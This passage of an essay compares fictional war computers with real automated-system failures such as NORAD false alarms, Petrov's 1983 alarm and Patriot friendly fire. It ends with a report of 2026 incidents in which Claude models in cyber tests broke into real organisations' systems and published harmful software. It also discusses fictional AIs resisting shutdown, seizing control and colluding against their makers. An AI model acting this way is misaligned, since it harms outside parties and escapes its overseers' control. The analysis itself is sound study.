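In the deterrence formula, *r* and *L* are the attacker's own estimates. A general who has never heard of the machine can't account for it, so a secret device adds nothing to deterrence but still carries the full risk of error. The Soviets switched the machine on before announcing it. If they had announced it first, they would have had some deterrence and no risk of error until they switched it on. A convincing fake would have been safer still because it could deter an attack without ever carrying that risk, as long as nobody discovered it was fake.

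Announcing a doomsday machine might have stopped the general in *Red Alert*, whose plan assumes that America can defeat Russia and survive. It would have been less likely to stop Ripper in *Dr. Strangelove*, and it could not have stopped the faulty component in *Fail-Safe*. Deterrence works on people who consider the consequences of their actions, but an automatic doomsday machine goes off after any explosion that meets its condition, including an unintended one.

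### WarGames and the crews who would not fire

At the start of *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force holds a surprise drill, and many of the officers in the missile silos are unwilling to turn their launch keys. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, wants to replace them with machines, while General Beringer wants "our boys" to stay in charge of the decision (Grasso, 2016, *Falken's Maze*). McKittrick wins, and control passes to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer that continuously plays war games and learns from them.

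McKittrick's argument comes from deterrence theory. If many crews will not fire, *r* is lower than the government thought, and an enemy who found out might risk an attack. But the drill also supports Beringer. There was no attack, so the officers who refused to fire were right, and a machine that fired on the same orders would have killed millions of people by mistake.

The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, began in 1979 with a story about a dying scientist and a brilliant, delinquent boy, and found the military plot through research. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls asking Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, whether an outsider could get into NORAD's computers. Ware said yes, because staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker also remembers NORAD's commander,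 General James Hartinger, saying that the Defense Department was always pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process. Hartinger liked the film's message that people should stay in it. Lasker was speaking decades later, but his account fits the film, in which Beringer also wants to keep people in the process.

The boy became David Lightman, a student in Seattle who dials phone numbers at random in search of a games company and reaches WOPR. He guesses the password that its designer, Stephen Falken, left behind, and chooses to play "Global Thermonuclear War" as the Soviet Union. WOPR shows the simulated attack on NORAD's screens, and the staff think it is real. David hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing, because it is trying to win and does not distinguish a game from a war.

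A computer can easily mistake a simulated attack for a real one, because it receives both simulations and radar reports as data, and they can look identical unless somebody labels them. In WarGames, NORAD makes a worse mistake by using one machine to play war games, supply the warning screens and control the missiles. If it had kept these jobs separate, David's game would not have affected the screens or the missiles.

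The officers believe the screens and raise the alert step by step. As hundreds of missiles appear to approach, Falken and David persuade them to wait for real explosions before firing back. The bases that should have been hit report that they are unharmed, and NORAD prepares to call off its retaliation.

Up to this point, the plot of *WarGames* doesn't need a thinking machine. A training program shown on the wrong screens would have caused the same crisis, and NORAD had already had real false alarms. Then WOPR starts guessing the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. No crews remain to refuse, and disconnecting the computer would launch all the missiles. Here the film partly resembles *Colossus*, since WOPR is pursuing a goal that people gave it, winning the game, by means they would reject.

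### What WOPR learns from noughts and crosses

Falken and David stop WOPR by making it play noughts and crosses against itself. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can work backwards from every finished board and show that neither player can force a win. WOPR gets one draw after another. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, tells Falken that "the only winning move is not to play", and gives up control of the missiles.

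This ends the crisis but mostly evades Wiener's old question of how to define winning. No character has to ask it, because WOPR's scoring already treats a ruined country as not having won. WOPR reaches the right conclusion only because of that rule. If it had awarded victory to the side with more survivors, many of the same plans would have produced a winner. Such a rule would not have been far-fetched, since Kahn, as Grasso recounts, argued that the West could survive a nuclear war and tried to estimate the deaths, cancers and surviving industry.

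The lesson also conflicts with the reason for building WOPR. An enemy who learned that the computer would never launch would have nothing to fear from it. The film begins with officers who will not turn their keys and ends with the computer that replaced them also refusing to launch, so McKittrick has as good a reason to replace the computer as he had to replace the crews.

Beringer could give McKittrick a better answer than anyone works out in the film, which is that deterrence does not require certain retaliation. If an attacker stands to lose a hundred times what he could gain, then under the formula any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough. Crews who sometimes refuse to launch would still be an adequate deterrent, and they might also stop a mistaken launch. But an attacker may believe that he can destroy most of the missiles first, which would reduce both *r* and *L*, so the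 argument depends on having forces that can survive a first strike.

The more practical solution in *WarGames* comes a few minutes before the computer plays noughts and crosses, when the officers hold off retaliating until they hear from the bases that were supposedly hit. Waiting requires a willingness to absorb a first strike if the warning is true, and enough protected missiles to retaliate afterwards, but it doesn't depend on the computer's judgment.

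### Safeguards that defeat one another

In all these stories, each part works roughly as its designers intended, but together the parts do something nobody wants. The real faults, including a bad guidance system, a failed component and a mad general, are small compared with the results, and designers of a nuclear force should expect all three sooner or later. Safeguards cause the rest of the damage. Grady has been trained to ignore recalls that could be fake, so he ignores a real one. Plan R lets the force retaliate without its leaders, which also allows Ripper to attack without them.

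These safeguards conflict because a nuclear force must fire whenever its leaders order it to and at no other time. A crew that doubts a recall order can obey it and risk falling for an enemy's trick, or ignore it and risk starting a war by mistake. Better authentication reduces both risks, but only while the equipment works and the people who hold the codes can be trusted.

Hartinger's remedy of keeping people in the decision is incomplete for the same reason. Grady and X-127 are both people, but neither prevents anything, because all their information comes through the system that has gone wrong, which also pressures them to act quickly. Brunner's officer and the officers at NORAD do better because they can check the warning against something outside that system, a crashed spacecraft or a base that answers when called, and still have time to act on what they find.

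## Whether the stories are forecasts or allegories

Sidney Hook checked *Fail-Safe* against the Air Force's real procedures, assuming that Burdick and Wheeler were making claims about them. Brians accepts that the novel's charges against the equipment have been answered, but thinks novels of this kind work mainly as metaphor. Critics of war-computer fiction divide in much the same way. Some read the computer as a symbol of the governments, armed forces and laboratories that built the real ones, while others read it as a claim about machines, one that can turn out to be true or false.

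### Edwards's closed world

The historian Paul Edwards, who doubted that SAGE would have worked in a war, gives the fullest version of the institutional reading. In "We Defend Every Place," the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), he borrows the book's title from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins. Hawkins used "closed world" for Shakespeare plays set in a castle or walled city, where everything bears on one conflict and the characters try to break in or get out.

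Edwards argues that American leaders came to see the world this way after 1947, when President Truman committed the country to containing communism. They saw the Soviet bloc as a closed society that American power had to surround, and the capitalist countries as a closed system that needed protection from it. Conflicts elsewhere also became part of the struggle between the two, so no part of the world lay outside it.

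Computers supported this picture by letting commanders in one room direct forces across an ocean, and by encouraging people to think of world politics as a system that good enough technology could manage.

Edwards's main example is Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the communist supply route through Laos. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors, shaped like twigs or animal droppings, to detect engine noise, body heat and the smell of urine. At a windowless centre in Thailand, computers showed the signals as white "worms" crawling across a map, calculated where each was heading and sent the position to patrolling jets. The computers could also release the bombs, so a pilot might only sit and watch the jungle explode. The process seldom took more than five minutes.

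The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee reported that the previous year's claims far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of trucks and bags of urine.

Edwards (1995), in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, likens the command centre in *WarGames* to the one in Thailand. He finds closed-world imagery in almost every element of *The Terminator*. Nearly all of the action takes place in enclosed spaces, and only two scenes are set in nature, one of them Sarah Connor's final drive towards the mountains. Kyle Reese dismisses a gunshot wound by saying that pain can be controlled. Edwards interprets Reese as showing that people who fight machines for long enough start to resemble them.

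The comparison fits the look and mood of the films well, but it fits the computers' abilities less well. The guerrillas' tricks defeated Igloo White, whereas Colossus and Skynet are very hard to fool. If these computers portray Cold War institutions, they match the Air Force's claims for its systems better than the systems' actual performance. Edwards's account allows for this, since he calls the closed world partly an "ideological mirage". He also argues that facts about military computing make the fiction believable, and that the fiction makes the military's vision of automated control seem coherent. A film that condemns a war computer can therefore still encourage viewers to believe in its powers.

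### Weapons that dictate strategy and weapons that end war

Brians reads the machines that fight on after their masters have gone, such as Dick's claws, as a simpler metaphor for how nuclear weapons "tend to acquire a life of their own". Somebody invents a weapon, and strategists must then design a war to fit it. Since the weapon is useful only as a deterrent, its makers end up serving it.

This metaphor depends on a factual claim about strategy, and the history of the real systems offers some evidence about it. The analyst who reported that people called SAGE "designed backward" was, like Brians, describing a machine that needed a use. Minuteman missiles made launch on warning possible, but officials like McNamara resisted it for years before the United States added a quick-launch option to its war plan. Nobody in Washington adopted Kahn's doomsday machine. Technology seems to have made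 some strategies tempting without making them inevitable.

Brians's defence of *Fail-Safe* also rests on the literal claim that any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely but the mere possibility is horrifying. How horrified readers should be depends on how likely such a war is, so they still have to ask Hook's question about the equipment.

H. Bruce Franklin, who served in the 1950s as a navigator and intelligence officer in the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force (Falcone, 2024, *In Memoriam*), traced the fear of machines to the nineteenth century in his history of fictional computers. In *War Stars* (1988), he gives the weapons a long history too, arguing that Americans have pursued an ultimate defensive weapon for two centuries, always expecting it to end war and bring their ideals to the world.

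Franklin begins with the inventor Robert Fulton. According to the bookseller Booktopia's summary, Fulton claimed that his submarine, torpedo and steam warship were purely defensive and would bring an age of reason without ignorance, monarchy or war. Between 1880 and the First World War, many novels imagined American superweapons, including the first fictional nuclear arms, that kept the world safe for democracy. Franklin follows this history to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, and his book's title reverses the plan's nickname, Star Wars.

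Fraser, writing for the British Academy, supports this account. Late nineteenth-century authors and publishers hoped for a weapon so terrible that it would prevent all violence, and American policymakers called the atomic bomb an "absolute weapon" after Hiroshima.

*Colossus* belongs to this tradition, although Jones was British. Forbin's computer is a defensive weapon that is supposed to end war. Unusually, it does, and the plot is about what people lose as a result. Franklin's reading explains why the President in the novel is so eager to switch the computer on, an eagerness that looks foolish if one thinks only about the engineering.

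Reviewers disagreed about Franklin's wider thesis. Kirkus Reviews found the book heavy-handed, while Isaac Asimov called it "totally convincing". Franklin draws on more than 200 novels and films, but anyone looking for superweapons that bring peace will find many in a century and a half of fiction. Showing that this fantasy dominated would also require counting the stories in which such weapons fail or make things worse.

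### The case for taking the stories at their word

A reader who treats every fictional computer as a symbol may miss an argument worth checking. Burdick and Wheeler said in their introduction that the danger was real, and the *WarGames* writers asked a RAND computer scientist whether their plot could happen, so it is fair to check how plausible these stories are. Jones's plot also implies that a machine ordered to prevent war has grounds for seizing power, and whether that reasoning is sound does not depend on what Colossus symbolises.

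Fiction has sometimes been right about machines when experts were wrong. Franklin recounts that Robert Willis, who explained in 1820 how a fake chess automaton worked, argued that no machine could adapt its play to a changing game. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1909), a machine plays chess and murders its inventor for beating it. Bierce was right that a machine could play chess, but Franklin notes that no real computer has yet reacted so badly to losing. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) describes home computers with screens and keyboards, connected to a central store of knowledge, at a time when most writers imagined either walking robots or giant installations.

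Bierce's story makes one claim about a machine's abilities and another about its motives, and if one comes true, that is no evidence for the other. The two kinds of claim should also be judged separately in stories about war computers, and stated as conditionals. In *Terminator 2*, the claim to test is that if a defence computer can learn and controls weapons, it will resist being switched off. The film's date for nuclear war, 29 August 1997, passed without one, but that does not make the film a failed forecast.

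A forecast is easy to confuse with a conditional claim about what would happen if a machine like Colossus were built. Strange Horizons, an online science fiction magazine, treats the film of *Colossus* as a cautionary tale. "Colossus", a critical essay on a University of Southern California site, calls the film's warning too implausible to have any effect, partly because such a machine was far beyond the technology of 1970. That is a fair objection to a film about the next few years, but it does not answer the conditional claim, which does not depend on when the machine is built.

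Oguz (2025), in *Authoritarian Recursions*, proposes a compromise, treating Skynet "not as prophecy, but as cautionary heuristics". A military system that learns from earlier engagements what a threat looks like may keep finding threats that fit that pattern, and Oguz sees Skynet as an image of this loop. The loop is a real possibility, but little of the idea comes from the films, where Reese says only that Skynet got smart and saw all people as a threat. Such a heuristic can suggest where to look for a fault, but someone still has to examine the system to find out whether the fault exists.

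### Asimov, Lem and the trouble with human machines

If the stories make claims about machines, people who know about machines can dispute them. Asimov objected to what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that any artificial being will turn on its maker. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they put hilts on knives, and his Three Laws of Robotics were a fictional version of those safeguards. They require a robot never to harm people, to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

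Jones anticipated the comparison with *Frankenstein*. In EBSCO's summary of Jones's novel, a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that everyone else should be made to read it.

Asimov's objection is fair to AM, which hates its makers for little more than having made it. It is weaker against Colossus, which does not rebel for the sake of rebelling. His remedy does not suit a war computer, because a machine that can never harm people cannot threaten to retaliate, and the government is paying for that threat. Even in "Runabout" (1942), the story that introduced the laws, a robot with no malice follows its instructions so literally that it gets stuck running in circles, because its order to fetch a mineral and its rule against endangering itself are equally strong.

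Stanisław Lem was a harsher critic. Franklin reports that Lem's essay "Robots in Science Fiction" (1969) attacked most science fiction, especially in English, for its facile treatment of thinking machines. Lem thought Asimov's laws gave a false picture of what was possible, since they only turned the villain of the old tales into a hero. His own novels show what he preferred. The swarm in *The Invincible* has nothing resembling a human mind. In *Fiasco* (1986), people's misplaced faith in a supercomputer's rationality helps lead a space mission to destroy the only alien intelligence that humans have met.

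These complaints barely weaken the stories as allegories. If AM stands for the people who built it, its hatred should be humanlike. Ower reads both AM and HAL as a "shadow" of their makers' spiritual failings, and his argument would fail if Ellison had made AM as alien as Lem's insects.

Recent scholars mostly worry about readers who take the allegory literally. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, points out that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not technology assessment. Drama needs characters, so writers make the AI humanlike or autonomous. Some of what looked exaggerated in 2021 looks less so now that AI systems hold conversations, write programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. But her main point does not depend on what machines can do. A resentful machine makes a better villain than one that follows a badly worded order, so writers would choose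 it even if the other kind were far more likely.

*Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) makes the more serious charge that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world. It traces the fear that AI threatens humanity's survival back to fiction, and criticises an industry that tries to turn fairy tales about living machines into science while the climate deteriorates. This history is incomplete, because Wiener based his warning on a working checkers program and used "The Monkey's Paw" only to explain it. The fear might also be justified even if it began in a story.

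Some people dismiss a worry because it resembles a film, which is no better an argument than citing the film as evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI, including one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who associates critics of technology with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, take a more practical approach to the gap between stories about killer robots and the questions policymakers are likely to face. They interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works. Their method is based on the assumption that reading more widely corrects for misleading stories.

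### When the enemy computers merge

The two readings differ most clearly on the joining of enemy computers, which happens in both *Colossus* and Ellison's story. Read as allegory, the merger means that the two sides' war machines resemble each other more than either side would admit. Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952) makes this nearly explicit by giving its two war computers the same name, EMSIAC. Ryder argues that these computers serve as scapegoats for human failings. Edwards's idea of a closed world fits the merger even better, since he describes the superpowers' interlocking moves as one system.

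One test of this reading is what each side built. If Blair is right about Soviet policy, both superpowers came to rely to some extent on launch on warning. But the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation, while the United States left the decision to launch to people.

The dates of the stories are also evidence. Brians found that writers in the early Cold War usually expected the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war, and that some began to question America's trustworthiness during the Vietnam War. Jones and Ellison published their stories about merging computers in 1966 and 1967, when readers might have been more sympathetic to a story about two equally dangerous sides. But *Limbo* paired its computers much earlier, and three works are too few to establish a pattern.

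An allegorical reading can also be too flexible. The factories in "Autofac" fight each other, and a critic could say that this represents the Cold War just as well as a story in which machines merge. To test the reading, the critic would have to predict something in advance, for instance that stories of merging become more common when the public sees the American and Soviet governments as alike, and then count the stories.

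Read as a forecast, the merger implies that separately built systems would cooperate. That depends on whether their orders specify a side, not just on how similar the systems are. Two copies of a chess program are identical, yet one can win only if the other loses. Colossus's order doesn't specify a side. If each government had told its computer to protect its own country, the computers would have been rivals even though their orders were almost word for word the same.

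Rivals might still make a deal. Suppose each computer values controlling the whole world at 100, has an even chance of winning it in an open fight, and loses 20 by fighting. A fight is then worth 30 to each, and dividing the world equally is worth 50. But if a surprise attack would succeed four times out of five, it is worth 60, and the deal holds only if each computer can watch the other closely enough to rule out surprise. Computers might manage this better than governments if they could inspect each other's programs. In the film, Colossus and Guardian start with multiplication tables, which would not show whether either is honest about its plans.

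*Colossus* gives a reason for its computers' merger that could apply to real machines. Ellison barely explains why the three AMs joined, so his version makes more sense as allegory.

Researchers could test the forecast by connecting AI systems from different developers, placing them on opposing sides of a simulated conflict, and recording how often they work together against the people who instructed them. Some orders should name a side to defend and others should not. If the systems joined forces only when no side was named, that would support Jones's explanation. If they joined forces despite orders to defend one side, something closer to AM's merger would look possible. The researchers would also have to account for the possibility that two present-day systems agree only because they learned from much of the same text, whereas Colossus and Guardian came from programmes that kept their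 work secret from each other.

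## How real automated systems have departed from their purpose

Several governments have built systems that report attacks or fire weapons with little human help, though none has built a machine like Colossus. Some of these systems have behaved in ways their makers never intended. Declassified papers and official inquiries describe the main cases in enough detail to compare them with the explanations fiction gives for a loss of control: the machine obeys its orders literally, has goals of its own, keeps operating after the war ends, or is an automatic system that needs no mind.

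### November 1979: an exercise on the warning screens

The Air Force wanted NORAD's computers to combine satellite and radar reports and show any attack at NORAD's headquarters, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979, the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

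Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test when the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives this account from declassified documents, correcting newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander, General Hartinger, did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a test centre outside the mountain that housed the warning system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

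The crisis in *WarGames* begins much like the 1979 false alarm, with a computer simulation mistaken for a real attack. In both cases, officers discovered the error by checking sources that the simulation had not reached. The 1979 alarm therefore supports only half of the explanation that doesn't require a thinking machine. A computer did make a mistake look like a war, but nobody had committed the country to responding automatically.

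Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a dismissive reply. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a chip that typed the number 2

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

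Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to their fellow senators, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes one such alert. At about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. A duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack.

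Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The Strategic Air Command could check what the satellites and radars had detected because it received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out.

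The procedures were harder to stop than the alarm. A Pentagon officer called a formal conference of commanders, partly to close the incident. The conference triggered routine precautions in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. It stayed up for several hours. The flight resembled Miller's empty bombers on a small, harmless scale, although people were carrying out the procedure.

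Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers then added a check on outgoing messages, gave NORAD a display of them and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. Later attempts to make the chip fail were unsuccessful, and Carter put an exclamation point beside that finding in his copy of the report.

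Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. GAO later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements can both be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but is still far from dropping a bomb. However, the senators' reassurance depends on the alarm having come on a quiet night. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. When journalists asked at the time what would happen if Soviet officers detected the American alert and responded to it, a defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

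The false alarm of June 1980 probably prompted a famous telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He woke at three in the morning to hear that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling the President when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. He had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, who blamed exercise tapes for the alarm. Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and the fault that month, which typed 2s in place of zeros, could easily have produced 2,200.

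### September 1983: Petrov and the sunlit clouds

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet control room when the country's early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missiles, and RFE/RL reports that the program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

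Petrov judged the alarm to be false. According to Physics Today, this was mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. He later described a funny feeling in his gut as well. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork.

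His distrust was reasonable. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. This design may have been acceptable for a government that expected a massive attack, as long as the people reading the screens understood this limit.

It is uncertain whether Petrov alone stood between the alarm and a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered calls that seemed to be requests for more information. If so, his superiors already had the alarm and wanted his opinion of it. They might have doubted it without him, or they might have been more frightened than he was.

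The 1983 alarm fits the same explanation as the American ones, a sensor error in a system with no goal, and again a person stopped it. But an engineer could not simply have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule. A rule to ignore small attacks would have rejected the 1983 alarm but accepted the 1979 one, because the exercise that caused it simulated a large attack. A rule to wait for a different kind of sensor would have rejected all three, but it would have added a delay of several minutes, which a government committed to launch on warning might not want to accept.

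### What an alarm is worth

Invented figures make these decisions easier to judge. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 peaceful days. Only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real, although most people would guess that any given alarm probably was.

In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. There would also be almost ten million peaceful days, with about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is therefore

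99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 per cent

The system is accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one.

Suppose a missile warning system raises a false alarm on average once every 2.7 years, and real attacks come once every 274 years. A person who receives the alarm can look for further evidence, but if the government connects the alarm directly to its missiles, the first alarm starts a war. The chance of ten years without a false alarm is under 3 per cent. Making the sensors more sensitive barely helps, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm about every 27,000 years.

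Cutting false alarms helps much more. If the missiles fire only when two systems of this quality agree, and the systems' errors are independent, about 91 per cent of double alarms are real. But if one in ten of the first system's false alarms also appears on the second, perhaps because data from both pass through the same computer, only about 9 per cent are real. In November 1979 the false attack appeared at several command posts at once, but their agreement didn't confirm it because they were all looking at one computer's output.

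The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 100, a single alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. A fixed rule for automatic launch would have to suit both crises and ordinary days, or someone would have to tell the machine how likely an attack was.

Real warning systems gave more grounds for caution than the fictional one. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Officers took four cases to the next level, all within eight months: the 1979 exercise, the faulty chip, rocket debris falling from orbit, and a real launch of Soviet missiles for troop training. None reached the last level, which would have brought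 in the President. A machine set to fire at the level these four cases reached would have started a war over the rocket debris in October 1979.

None of this rules out automatic launch under stricter conditions than a warning. The Soviet Union appears to have built something of that kind.

### How automatic Perimeter was

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike could kill them and destroy their command posts before they ordered retaliation. In the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter to make sure the order would still go out. The National Security Archive, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes it as semi-automatic. If certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles still in their silos.

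On this account, Perimeter was much less automatic than the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, because people had to act before anything was launched. A false alarm like Petrov's, caused by sunlight on clouds, would not have been enough by itself, because the system required signs of a nuclear explosion. Perimeter might even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that his country will retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

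But the human safeguard was probably weaker than it sounds. By the time it mattered, the officers would have lost contact with everyone who could give them orders, and most of what they knew about the outside world would have come through the system. X-127 in *Level 7* is in a similar position when he pushes his buttons. Bruce Blair, who learned of Perimeter after the Cold War, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

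Nobody outside Russia knows in detail how Perimeter determined whether its conditions were met, whether the officers were free to refuse, or how the system has changed since. It may still have been in service in the early 1990s, but answering the other questions would require Russian documents. Perimeter is good evidence that a government wanted a partly automatic deterrent, but because there is no public account of it failing, it provides very little evidence about how such a system fails.

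### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has fired on the wrong targets in combat. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's permission to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, warned in a 1992 paper against using the automatic mode in such airspace.

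On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) lists the causes that a board of inquiry found. Programmers had based the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile on many types from around the world, which made it broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment was not answering signals, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had no codes for the simpler identification system that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

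The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

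Commanders responded by keeping their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at whatever the computer has classified as a missile. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

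Among these cases, the loss of the F/A-18 is the clearest real example of literal obedience, though on a very small scale. "Ready" meant one thing to the officer and another in the Patriot system, which acted on the second meaning within seconds. The Tornado's loss was partly similar, because the programmers wrote a definition that covered more than the threat they had in mind. In both cases, Patriot's only goals were those its makers had given it. Nobody stopped either missile, and the shootings ended only when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own judgement.

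Patriot also illustrates the base-rate problem. Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel's report to the Pentagon, says Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, during a period with 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot engaged two of those flights by mistake, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which looks excellent. But there were so few enemy missiles that the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

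The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but Hawley doubts that this is enough. A general asked him how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of work. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules say about human control. The Tornado shootdown supports his argument, since a person made the decision to fire and this did not prevent the mistake. People at NORAD caught every error, but they had several minutes and a second source of information, while the Patriot crew had one minute and almost nothing to check except the screen displaying the error.

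### 2026: AI models that took the internet for a simulation

All these systems followed rules that engineers had written. The most recent cases involve large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and that developers can set up to converse, plan and act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests new ones for hacking ability by asking them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target in a made-up scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. In September it reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

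In all four cases, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests, which an outside company had built, had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, but assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model tested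 at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a complete replica, but eventually realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic discovered the incidents only afterwards, by searching its records.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as something close to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now considers the incidents misalignment, in which the models used methods their developers did not intend and would reject. It says that biased reasoning led the models to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless in finishing the task.

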